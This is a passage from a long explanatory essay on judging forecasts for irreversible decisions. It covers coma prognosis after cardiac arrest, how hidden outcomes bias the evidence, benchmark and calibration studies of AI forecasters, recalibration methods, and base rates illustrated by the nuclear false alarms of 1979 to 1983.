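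There is no agreed limit on this rate. *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025* (Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 640 healthcare providers, 51% of whom would accept a rate of at most 0.1% when withdrawing treatment. The formal standard has been much looser. In a 2014 statement, the same two organizations counted a predictor among the most robust if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate was below 5%. By the arithmetic of the last section, meeting a 5% limit takes about 60 recovered patients with no false positives, while meeting a 0.1% limit takes about 3,000.

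Since 2021 the European guidelines have required at least two unfavorable signs that agree. The current list has six:

- no reflexes in the pupils and corneas
- no response in the brain's cortex when a nerve in the arm is stimulated
- severely suppressed brain waves on an EEG
- a high blood level of neuron-specific enolase, a protein that damaged nerve cells release
- prolonged, generalized jerking
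- extensive injury on a brain scan

If two tests each had a false-positive rate of 3% and their errors were independent, both would be wrong for 0.09% of recoverable patients. But sedatives can suppress both reflexes and brain waves. If lingering sedation caused all the errors on both tests, the combined rate would still be 3%. Combining tests helps most when their errors have different causes, as with a blood test and an EEG.

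Waiting also lets sedatives clear and gives the brain time to recover. Absent pupil reflexes are an unreliable sign of a poor outcome in the first hours but a very reliable one after about four days. Nolan and colleagues advise drawing conclusions no earlier than 72 hours after the heart restarts. The American Heart Association's *Part 11* (2025), the corresponding US guideline, counts the 72 hours from when the patient is back at normal temperature and off sedatives, so the wait is typically at least five days for cooled patients. It also recommends several kinds of test and calls specificity (100% minus the false-positive rate) the most important property of a test that predicts a poor outcome.

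Waiting loses some information, however. According to *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest*, the worst EEG patterns at 12 hours identify about half of the patients who will have poor outcomes, compared with 20% at 36 hours and 10% after a week. Countries also differ on how much evidence is enough. *A Critical Review on Misleading Evidence in Cardiac Arrest Trials* reports that the German Society of Neurology requires three unfavorable signs before calling treatment futile, while the European guideline requires two before calling a poor outcome likely.

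### Evidence from patients who stayed on treatment

These rules are only as reliable as the studies behind them, and errors in most of those studies could have gone undetected. A 2013 review that Nolan and colleagues cite found that 64 of 73 studies were at risk of self-fulfilling prophecy, because the doctors who decided on treatment knew the test results.

The most useful evidence comes from places where doctors don't withdraw treatment. Two studies have validated the 2021 European rule and found no false positives. One, mostly in central and northern Europe, had a confidence interval of 0–1.2% for the false positive rate. The other, in South Korea, had an interval of 0–3.4%. The Korean result is less precise but more trustworthy because doctors there did not withdraw treatment. Even the narrower European interval includes rates up to twelve times the 0.1% that most of the surveyed providers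 wanted.

*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients in Germany who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. Single signs were often wrong in the first week. Absent reflexes wrongly predicted a poor outcome for 17.2% of the patients who did well, and the EEG did so for 10.5%.

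Predictions based on two or more unfavorable signs were much more reliable, but not perfect. Of the 30 patients who had enough tests by day 7 and a good outcome, one had two unfavorable signs, a false-positive rate of 3.3%. But a family wants to know how many patients with two unfavorable signs did well, which was 1 in 15, or 6.7%. By the second week, that patient had no unfavorable signs, and no patient with two or more had a good outcome. Because this result rests on at most 33 good outcomes, it excludes only false-positive rates above about 9%.

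This study doesn't completely avoid the problem of hidden outcomes, because it left out 39 patients whose treatment was withdrawn early. Goetze and colleagues found that these patients' test results resembled those of patients who did badly under continued care. That is reassuring, but it can't show what would have happened to any of the 39 if treatment had continued. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports similarly reassuring results from a German hospital, where doctors followed patients who had stayed on treatment despite poor findings and saw no unexpected late recoveries.

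The two-sign rule is probably about as safe as it looks, at least after two weeks, but it leaves many patients without a prognosis. In *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest*, it made no false-positive errors but identified only about 60% of poor outcomes. In the German study, two or more signs by day 14 identified less than a quarter. Doctors sometimes stop treatment anyway. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports early limits on treatment for about a third of patients whose prognosis was indeterminate. A model trained on such hospitals' records would learn to count the deaths that followed as evidence of hopeless injuries.

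Developers of AI models can avoid this by choosing their data well. *A machine learning framework for multimodal temporal prediction of neurological outcome* uses South Korean patients, all of whom received continued intensive care. But well-chosen data can still include too few patients. Goetze and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined age, test results and a score for signs of consciousness. Its AUC was 0.925, but only 20 of the 74 patients in its data had good outcomes. Even if the model had made no false-positive errors at some cut-off, the data would rule out only false-positive rates above about 14%. For a model that might inform withdrawal of treatment, the false-positive rate at the cut-off where doctors would stop treatment, and the upper limit on that rate, matter much more than the AUC.

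### AI forecasters and "what if" questions

General AI forecasters can already answer questions about actions. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a feature that takes a condition from the user and forecasts the outcome if the condition holds and if it doesn't, producing both forecasts together to keep them consistent. Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, and a conditional forecast may not give the causal effect that the user wants to know.

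Alexander reports that, about a year before November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models did not seem to fully understand what a conditional was. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought current systems were still worse at this than top superforecasters, but would not guess how the systems compared with an average smart person. An AI's reputation on ordinary tournament questions is therefore weak evidence of how well it can compare two courses of action for a flood agency.

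Causal forecasts are even harder to test, since only one of the possible actions happens. Alexander's example is whether a Democratic win would hurt the economy, when a bad economy may cause Democrats to win. An AI could in principle separate these two effects by forecasting every combination of the relevant circumstances. Ten yes/no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask of a person, but an AI would only need more computation. At least one company tries something similar, and nobody has studied how well it works.

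The institute plans to find out with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position. Lee and colleagues have built a first version. They copy a saved game, change one thing, such as a civilization's form of government, let the computer play on, and score forecasts against what happens in the altered game. They call the causal part a demonstration, and the next section covers its early results alongside other evidence on AI calibration. The method reveals the outcome of both actions. But no one in the game reads the forecasts, so researchers can't use it to test whether a forecaster would do well when its forecasts change what people do.

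### Ways to uncover hidden outcomes

The cleanest remedy is a trial that randomizes access to the forecasts, since randomizing the withdrawal of life support would be indefensible. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a model to randomly selected caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. This measures whether the model helps, which is what a hospital most needs to know. It doesn't establish that a forecast of 5% is accurate, because doctors in both groups may still withdraw treatment from the same patients.

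Delaying an irreversible action provides more evidence of whether the forecast was right. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for the TEMP-CARE trial, doesn't allow doctors to withdraw life-sustaining treatment for a presumed poor outcome before a formal assessment at 72 hours, with exceptions for cases such as irreversible failure of several organs. The physician who makes the assessment doesn't know which trial treatment the patient received and gives no advice on withdrawal. A longer delay would expose more mistakes, but it would also impose treatment that some patients would have refused, and researchers shouldn't override patients' known wishes for the sake of better data.

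Researchers can avoid that conflict by using data from places with other policies, where the treatment would have continued anyway. Goetze and colleagues cite an Italian study, along with a Korean one, in which doctors did not withdraw treatment and every recommended pair of signs had a specificity of 100%. However, the results may not carry over to hospitals with different patients and care.

In a silent trial, the people treating the patient don't see the model's forecasts, so the forecasts can't cause the outcomes they predict. Nolan and colleagues note that hiding an EEG or a brain scan would be unethical because it may show seizures or pressure that doctors can treat. Hiding a probability calculated from those tests is easier to justify while nobody knows whether it helps. But doctors may still reach the same pessimistic conclusion themselves. If they withdraw treatment from most of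 the patients to whom the model gives a 1% chance, the model's errors will remain hidden.

### The requirement

A forecast for an irreversible decision should give the probability of the outcome under each available action, and its developers should validate it on cases where the action did not decide the outcome. For life support, the forecast should include the probability that the patient will regain consciousness within six months if treatment continues, and developers should test it on patients whose treatment continued for reasons unrelated to their prognosis. For a dam, the forecast should give separate probabilities of failure with the reservoir full and with the water lowered.

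The best objection is that nobody can check a conditional forecast, whereas an unconditional one eventually resolves. Only one action happens for each patient, and the cases that would test the other may be missing or unrepresentative. In the example with the misleading 1%, doctors withdrew treatment from 475 of the 500 patients. The true recovery rate with treatment was 1% if none of those 475 would have recovered with treatment, and 96% if all of them would have. Without further assumptions, the record isn't enough to narrow that range.

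Such records do contain little evidence, as the objection says, but the unconditional forecast contains no more. It resolves easily because it isn't conditional on continuing treatment, but the family wants to know the chance of recovery if treatment continues. Five of the 25 patients who stayed on treatment recovered. If their families' insistence was unrelated to their chances, this gives an estimate of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 41%. A family that would continue for any chance above 10% can't be certain from this that it should, but it has a much better reason to wait another week than the 1% forecast gave it.

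## How well calibrated AI forecasters are

The last three sections relied mostly on invented forecasters whose true error rates are known. We can judge real AI forecasters only by their records. Those records show that the best systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters, but they contain much less evidence about calibration, and hardly any about whether events given a 1% chance happen 1% of the time.

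### Accuracy in 2026

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, and software generates the rest from data series such as share prices. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, which led the ranking, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. The data are therefore compatible with equal accuracy but don't establish it. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions from prediction platforms.

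The institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that grows less reliable with time. Many of the confidence intervals also overlap, and the institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026, and questions that forecasters answer with quantiles instead of a single probability. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes parity in *Not So Fast*. It reports that AI has not equaled superforecasters in its client work, but adds that this is a small sample.

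Metaculus has people and AI systems answer the same new questions, so it needs no such adjustment. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the four tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025, the bots trailed by 9 to 20 points per question. In spring 2026 they trailed by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. For summer 2026, Wilson reports a gap of 0.26 points (p = 0.935). On a yes/no question, that gap is the difference between giving the actual outcome 60% and 60.2%.

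The tie is between teams, though. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, and a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points. Someone who buys a single AI forecaster may get considerably worse forecasts than the professionals make.

ForecastBench also shows entrants the current market price for each question from a prediction platform. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that an entrant who submitted that price unchanged would score 70.9 on the Brier Index, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better. In a stricter test against the newer price from the day the forecasts were due, 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. After a correction for multiple testing, none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

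ForecastBench's own baseline models, which have no search tools, scored 51.5 on these questions without the market price and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50% scores 50, so nearly all of the models' improvement over that baseline came from the price. Even with the price, they scored lower than they would have by copying it.

### What a tie leaves open at 1%

Suppose that ten of the 99 spring questions on Metaculus were about events with a true probability of 1%, and that the bots forecast 0.1% while the professionals forecast 1%. This tenfold error would lower the bots' expected score by 1.4 points on each of the ten questions, or 0.14 points per question over all 99. The interval around the spring result was more than seven points wide, too wide to detect a difference that small.

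The Brier score is even less sensitive. The same error worsens it by 0.000081 on each such question, and the uncertainty about Cassi's margin over the market is roughly 200 times as large, at about 0.017 in each direction. The human data are also limited, because only 57 of the market questions that superforecasters answered in 2024 have resolved. Even if they had given all 57 events a low probability and none had happened, that record could not support a probability below about 5%.

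ForecastBench contains many small probabilities, because half of its market questions have a price within five points of 0 or 100%. But on those questions, a system can be about as well calibrated as the market by staying close to the price. Dominus found 77 sets of forecasts whose correlation with the market price was above 0.95. This doesn't prove copying, since a good independent forecaster would also end up near a good price. Staying close to the price helps with an election, but a flood agency usually has no market to consult about its dam.

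### Why calibration studies disagree

Two studies from late 2025 measured calibration directly, both with questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market, and reached opposite conclusions.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on KalshiBench, a new set of 300 questions that resolved in October and November 2025. The models saw only each question and its resolution rules, with no search tools or market prices. Nel found all five overconfident, with expected calibration errors (average gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) from 0.120 to 0.395. Only Claude Opus 4.5 got a better Brier score than it would have by always stating the base rate of 40%.

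*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 events, 76% of them in sports, in a benchmark called Prophet Arena. Every model received the same news reports and current market prices. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had calibration errors of about 0.04, lower than the market's 0.069.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how Nel's models interpreted the instructions. Nel asked them for a yes/no answer and then for the probability that the answer was "yes", so a model that answers "no" should give a number below 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did, but GPT-5.2 did so for only one of its 231 "no" answers. It evidently gave its confidence in its own answer instead, so its confident "no" answers were recorded as high probabilities of "yes".

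| Model | Answered "no" | Gave "yes" less than 50% | Reported calibration error | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 4.5 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 16.0 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 12.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 9.4 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 14.8 points |

The last column is a cruder measure, but the mix-up affects it much less, and it still shows overconfidence in every model. When the models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. So Nel's conclusion still holds, but the reported errors for the last four models are probably much too large. The finding that extended reasoning made GPT-5.2 the worst calibrated is not reliable.

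Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, gave 36 events a probability below 10%. Its forecasts for them averaged 5.4%, but 7 of the 36 (19%) happened. This gap is the most worrying result for a decision that depends on a small probability.

A later study also withheld outside information. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, about half of which resolved on or after June 30, 2025. Nearly all of this later half was new to three of the four Claude models, but about 40% of the later questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered had resolved before its training data ended. On the later half, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, modestly better than the 0.216 from always stating the base rate. Li and colleagues split the score into three parts:

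$$\text{Brier}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, which for Claude Opus was $0.012-0.034+0.215=0.193$. The square root of that reliability gives a typical gap of 11 percentage points. The same calculation on Nel's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 gives 14 points, so the two studies that withheld information agree fairly well about Claude.

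Prophet Arena seems to differ mainly because of the information it gives the models. Their Brier scores were worst when Yang and colleagues removed both the news and the market prices, and almost as good with prices alone as with both. The models also tended to move market probabilities near 0% or 100% toward the middle. This may have improved their calibration, but it didn't make them better informed. Betting $1 on each market according to GPT-5's forecasts would have returned an average of 94 cents.

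Results also depend on the mix of questions. In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.205 on sports and 0.123 on weather, a much larger difference than any between versions of Claude. The age of the models can't explain the disagreement, because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which did well in Prophet Arena, are older than the versions that Nel tested. Most systems in use at the end of 2026 run on newer models, so all of these results are limited evidence about them.

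Even the good result from Prophet Arena doesn't show that forecasts of 1% are well calibrated, because its lowest bin covers every forecast from 0 to 10%, as does Nel's. The flood forecasts in the third section had an average calibration error of only 0.0009, even though floods given a 1% chance happened 10% of the time. An average error of 0.04 is over forty times larger, so it allows much worse errors at small probabilities.

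### Forecasts of fast growth that may reverse

A flood agency often wants to know how high the river might go, as well as the probability of a yes/no event. A forecaster can answer with quantiles. For example, a 90% quantile of 4 meters means a 90% chance that the river stays at or below 4 meters. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models give worse quantile forecasts on one type of series.

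They used two related scores. The quantile loss for a forecast $q$ of the quantile at level $\tau$, when the outcome is $y$, is

$$\ell_\tau(q,y)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

If the 90% quantile is 1,000 cases of a disease and only 100 occur, the loss is $0.1\times900=90$. If 1,900 occur, it is $0.9\times900=810$. An outcome above a 90% quantile should be rare, so the loss for it is nine times as heavy. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, judges the whole forecast distribution $F$:

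$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{z\ge y\}\bigr)^2dz .$$

The continuous ranked probability score adds up Brier scores over every threshold $z$, like the score for river heights in the fourth section, but weights them all equally. It also equals twice the quantile loss averaged over all quantile levels. Lower scores are better, and there is no upper limit.

Quantile loss can differ greatly between forecasters who get the same Brier score on a single threshold. Suppose two forecasters both give a 30% chance of more than 500 cases, but one puts the 90% quantile at 1,000 cases and the other at a million. If 100 cases occur, both get a Brier score of 0.09, but the second forecaster's quantile loss is 99,990, more than a thousand times the first one's.

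Merrill and colleagues asked up to 30 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, to forecast five quantiles from 10% to 90%. They calculated the rank correlation between a model's general capability, measured by an index of benchmark results, and the quality of its forecasts. A positive correlation means more capable models forecast better.

| What the models forecast | Score | Rank correlation with capability | 95% interval |
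|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated worlds, nearest date | CRPS | +0.67 | |
| Simulated worlds, furthest date | CRPS | −0.42 | −0.72 to −0.02 |
| Simulated worlds, yes/no questions | Brier | +0.45 | |
| Synthetic epidemics | CRPS | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Linear growth with the same kind of crash | CRPS | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | CRPS | +0.64 | +0.33 to +0.85 |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | CRPS | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |
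| Modern influenza | CRPS | +0.14 | (p = 0.50) |

The simulated worlds come from Freeciv, the strategy game described in the last section. Models read a report on a saved game and forecast quantities such as a civilization's treasury or territory. For the furthest date, the correlation was negative for all four quantities that often fall and positive for the two that rarely or never fall, such as the number of technologies. Only the treasury result was statistically significant on its own.

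The problem was at the top of the distribution. For the 90% quantile, the correlation fell from +0.78 on the nearest date to −0.57 on the furthest, while for the 10% quantile it hardly changed. More capable models detected the growth and raised their upper quantiles to follow it, then scored very badly when the growth stopped.

To find out which feature of the game caused this, Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics using a standard model in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. Cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. The AI models saw 60 steps from the growth period, without being told what the numbers counted, and had to forecast up to 210 steps ahead. As a control, the researchers generated series that grew linearly and then dropped in the same way. The more capable models did better on these.

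If growth continues unchanged for 210 more steps, a quantity that doubles every 30 steps will be 128 times as large, while one that has grown in a straight line from zero for 60 steps will be only 4.5 times as large. A forecaster who expects the trend to continue will therefore be wrong by far more if the exponential trend crashes than if the linear one does.

Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so the correlations can't isolate a cause. Merrill and colleagues therefore compared a smaller and a larger version of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Both greater size and assistant training made long-range forecasts of the epidemics worse. Assistant training multiplied the CRPS by at least ten on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and on 63% for the larger. It did not have this effect on straight-line series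 without a crash.

These artificial epidemics all end in a decline, so a forecaster who rightly allowed for continued growth would look bad on this test, which is a version of the forecaster's dilemma. The same problem applies to the real series of Covid-19 cases, US house prices from 2003 to 2006 and hyperinflations, which Merrill and colleagues chose because a reversal had occurred. The correlations on these real series were between −0.54 and −0.67.

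The measles data avoid this problem because they cover all 35 seasons from 1928 to 1962, before the US had a vaccine. They include all 1,339 state-seasons with enough data. Given 12 weeks of case counts, more capable models were better at forecasting the next two weeks but worse at forecasting about three months ahead or more. Their upper quantiles were high, which suited the severe seasons, but most seasons were ordinary. Capability made almost no difference to the Brier score.

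Influenza showed no reversal. Merrill and colleagues had predicted that the effect requires explosive growth, and even the most explosive historical flu epidemics had a median overshoot of only about three times. Their explanation is sensible, although the historical test had just seven models. It also suggests that the effect is limited to some series rather than a general failure on epidemics.

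The result is less alarming for a user with a full AI forecaster, because nobody has tested the epidemics with a system that reasons at length, searches for information and averages several runs. Outside the game, Merrill and colleagues set reasoning models to minimal effort. They consider this conservative, because in the game the correlation was even worse among models that reasoned (−0.56).

The models also were not told what the numbers measured, whereas a health agency would tell its forecaster that it was asking about measles. When the researchers named the country and starting date of the Covid-19 series, the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. Some of that improvement may come from memorization, since the models' training data covered the pandemic. For measles, the researchers added one sentence saying that the series described a communicable disease, and the 20-week correlation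 rose from −0.50 to −0.08. Memorization is a less likely explanation for this change, because the sentence did not name the disease, place or year.

Naming the subject made no difference to forecasts of hyperinflation, although models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly. Knowing the history is evidently not enough for a model to forecast sensibly from it. When forecasting Brazilian prices, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilize them, but it still followed the trend. Its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

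The sign of the correlation depended on the score, even for identical forecasts. When Merrill and colleagues derived yes/no probabilities from the same quantiles for the four quantities that can fall, the correlation with capability was +0.50. Both scores are valid. Officials who only need the probability that a river will top its banks can choose the system with the best Brier score at that height. But if they are deciding how much of a valley to flood, a greatly exaggerated upper quantile, which yes/no tests would not have revealed, could lead them to destroy homes unnecessarily.

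### A model's forecasts of its own success

Researchers have also asked a model to forecast its own ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The model stated a probability for each, then worked on all of them for almost three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated.

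On the remaining 87 conjectures, the model gave itself a 62% chance of success on average, so it would have solved about 54 if it were well calibrated. It solved 9, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for forecasting 50% every time. Its forecasts were still useful for ranking the conjectures. About 71% of the time, a conjecture it solved had a higher forecast than one it failed to solve. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70.

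The model's choice of problems doesn't excuse the error, because more than half of the problems it rated above 50% would have been solved if its forecasts had been calibrated. Because of that selection, the study doesn't show how well calibrated the model's forecasts are below 50%. The nine successes were also related, since one method produced three of them and another produced two, so the 10% success rate is less certain than a count of 87 suggests.

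Human forecasters had made the opposite error on a related subject. They repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would progress, including in mathematics, as the fourth section described. Raising every forecast about AI and mathematics to correct for that error would have made this model's forecasts even worse.

### Recalibration

A forecaster that ranks cases well but states the wrong numbers is a good candidate for recalibration. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHAIN*, include the standard methods among those they compare. Platt scaling, applied to probabilities, fits two constants to past results:

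$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Values of $b$ above 1 push forecasts away from 50% and values below 1 pull them toward it, while $a$ shifts all forecasts up or down. Temperature scaling keeps $a$ at zero and fits only $b$. The AIA Forecaster's correction, described in the first section, is the same curve with $a=0$ and $b=\sqrt3$.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher forecast never means a lower probability. It sorts past forecasts into groups from lowest to highest and replaces the forecasts in each group with the frequency at which the predicted events happened. Whenever events in one group happened less often than those in the group below it, the method merges the two groups and uses their combined frequency.

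As an example, the next table applies both methods to the conjecture results by band, and then to a forecast of 1%, which the model never gave.

| Average stated probability | Conjectures | Solved | After isotonic regression | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 42 | 2 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 62.1% | 19 | 1 | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| 72.4% | 17 | 3 | 17.6% | 15.1% |
| 82.5% | 8 | 3 | 33.3% | 29.5% |
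| 90.0% | 1 | 0 | 33.3% | 51.9% |
| 1.0% | 0 | 0 | 4.8% | 0.005% |

Between 50% and 85%, Platt scaling (with best-fitting constants $a=-3.14$ and $b=1.46$) and isotonic regression roughly agree, and both greatly improve on the original numbers. At 1%, there is no data to support either method's result, and the two differ by a factor of about 900. Extending the Platt scaling curve lowers the 1% to one chance in 19,000. Isotonic regression has no curve to extend, but holding its lowest value flat raises the 1% to 4.8%.

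A real forecaster's record usually includes some low forecasts, but they have little influence on the fitted curve. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 past forecasts were 1% and that the true rate for them was 3%. Those 50 forecasts would produce 1.5 events on average instead of 0.5, and a difference of one event has little effect on the fit when there are hundreds of events in the middle of the scale. The curve will therefore fit the middle and extend the slope there into the tail. Isotonic regression can be worse, because if none of those 50 events happened, it may replace 1% with exactly 0, although 50 cases without an event can't rule out a true rate as high as about 6%.

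A correction can also move forecasts in the wrong direction. The $\sqrt3$ formula helps when a model hedges, as the models in Prophet Arena did when they had market prices. For the conjectures, it would have raised a 62% forecast to 70%, when the right answer was about 10%. Nel's models were also overconfident, so their forecasts needed to move toward the middle. Whether a system hedges or is overconfident depends partly on the information it receives, so developers who add a search tool may need to replace a correction that worked before.

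How a model is used can also change its calibration. Liu and colleagues tested the small model GPT-4o-mini on four sets of forecasting questions. Its average calibration error was 0.20 when it answered directly, 0.17 when it reasoned step by step, and 0.32 inside an existing forecasting method called AutoCast. GPT-4o-mini is old, so the exact figures matter little now, but the comparison shows that a model's good calibration record doesn't automatically carry over to a product built on it.

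### The requirement

Before anyone uses an AI forecaster for an irreversible decision, its developers should test the exact system that will produce the forecast, including the model version, the prompt, the search tools, the number of runs, any market prices and any recalibration. They should use scores that are sensitive to the tail and repeat the test whenever the model changes. If the question concerns a quantity, they should test full distributions and report the quantile loss at high levels as well as the CRPS. If market prices won't be available for the real decision, they should withhold them from the test.

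A newer model is not a safe substitute for an older one with a good record. In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly worse overall than Opus 4.1, and the difference was statistically significant. On the 34 geopolitical questions, the older model's Brier score was 0.102 and the newer one's was 0.229. Thirty-four questions are too few to show that the newer model is generally worse at geopolitics, but a user who had relied on the older model's score would have expected much better forecasts on these questions than the newer model gave.

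Developers should compare versions on the same questions, because published scores can change even when the forecasts stay the same. Dominus calculated that the superforecasters' market score on ForecastBench fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts all dated from 2024. The pool of questions had become harder, which changed the scale.

Testing very low forecasts takes a long time, because supporting a claim of "below 1%" requires about 300 resolved cases with no events. If a tenth of the questions in a 500-question round receive forecasts that low, a system needs six rounds to collect them, and by then its developers may have replaced the model. Testing a new model on old questions is faster, but its training data may contain the answers. Questions about simulated worlds resolve immediately and can reveal faults like the exaggerated upper quantiles, but a good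 record in a strategy game is weak evidence that a system's forecasts about dams are well calibrated.

On the day a new model arrives, users can compare the old and new systems' forecasts on the same open questions. The old system's track record remains reasonable evidence of how reliable a forecast is only where the two nearly agree. Where they disagree, better average accuracy can't settle which one to believe. If the old system's forecast is a 1% chance that a dam will fail, the new system's is 6% and the agency's threshold is 3.3%, the agency should look for the fact or assumption that accounts for the difference. Until it finds one, its forecast is a range from 1% to 6%, which includes the threshold.

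## Base rates and reference classes

If one AI forecaster gives a dam a 1% chance of failing and another gives it 6%, they may have found the same evidence but started from different base rates, or figures for how often dams fail in general. When an event is rare, the base rate can outweigh even very good evidence.

### A good alarm for a rare event

Suppose a warning system is right 99% of the time both ways. It sounds in 99% of attacks and stays silent on 99% of the occasions when there is no attack. If an attack happens on one occasion in 10,000, Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack $A$ after a warning $W$:

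$$P(A\mid W)=\frac{P(W\mid A)\,P(A)}{P(W\mid A)\,P(A)+P(W\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)}=\frac{0.99\times0.0001}{0.99\times0.0001+0.01\times0.9999}\approx1\%.$$

Attacks occur on 100 of a million occasions, and the system detects 99 of them. It also raises a false alarm on 1% of the 999,900 occasions without an attack, or 9,999 times. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real.

The rule is easier to use with odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence appears when the event happens divided by how often it appears when the event doesn't. The alarm's ratio is 0.99/0.01 = 99, so it raises the odds from 1/9,999 to 1/101. If a second, independent system of the same quality also sounds, the probability rises to about 50%. If the second system stays silent, the probability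 falls back to 1 in 10,000.

### The missile alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

In the early hours of November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defense command, showed a mass Soviet missile attack because a simulation had got into the live display. A military assistant phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 missiles and then called back to report 2,200. According to a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when the assistant phoned again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

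The same false data appeared on screens at three command centers, so the three displays counted as a single alarm. Independent sensors showed that the data was wrong. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote in a report to Carter that the warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches (forwarded in Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). The radars detected no missiles from submarines, although the display showed more than 200 approaching. Officers noticed such anomalies within a minute and judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

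In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent computer chip replaced zeros with 2s, producing false reports of first 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines. Bomber crews started their engines, but commanders called off the alert because the sensors showed no missiles.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on high clouds for one US missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that a real US attack would have involved many more than five missiles. He also doubted the satellite system, which WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) describes as fairly new. Ground radar showed nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because radar would have detected real missiles only some minutes later.

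Petrov's main argument was about the likelihood ratio. If 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with five missiles, and 1 in 10 false alarms would show five, then seeing five missiles divides the odds of an attack by ten. The same argument would have failed in 1979, when the display showed the all-out attack that everyone expected.

The operators also had some idea of the base rates. The National Security Archive notes that a surprise attack in quiet times was a remote possibility, because nuclear war was more likely to grow out of a confrontation such as the Cuban missile crisis. Tensions were fairly low in November 1979, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that this made people skeptical of the warning from the beginning. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that false alarms were "not a rare occurrence".

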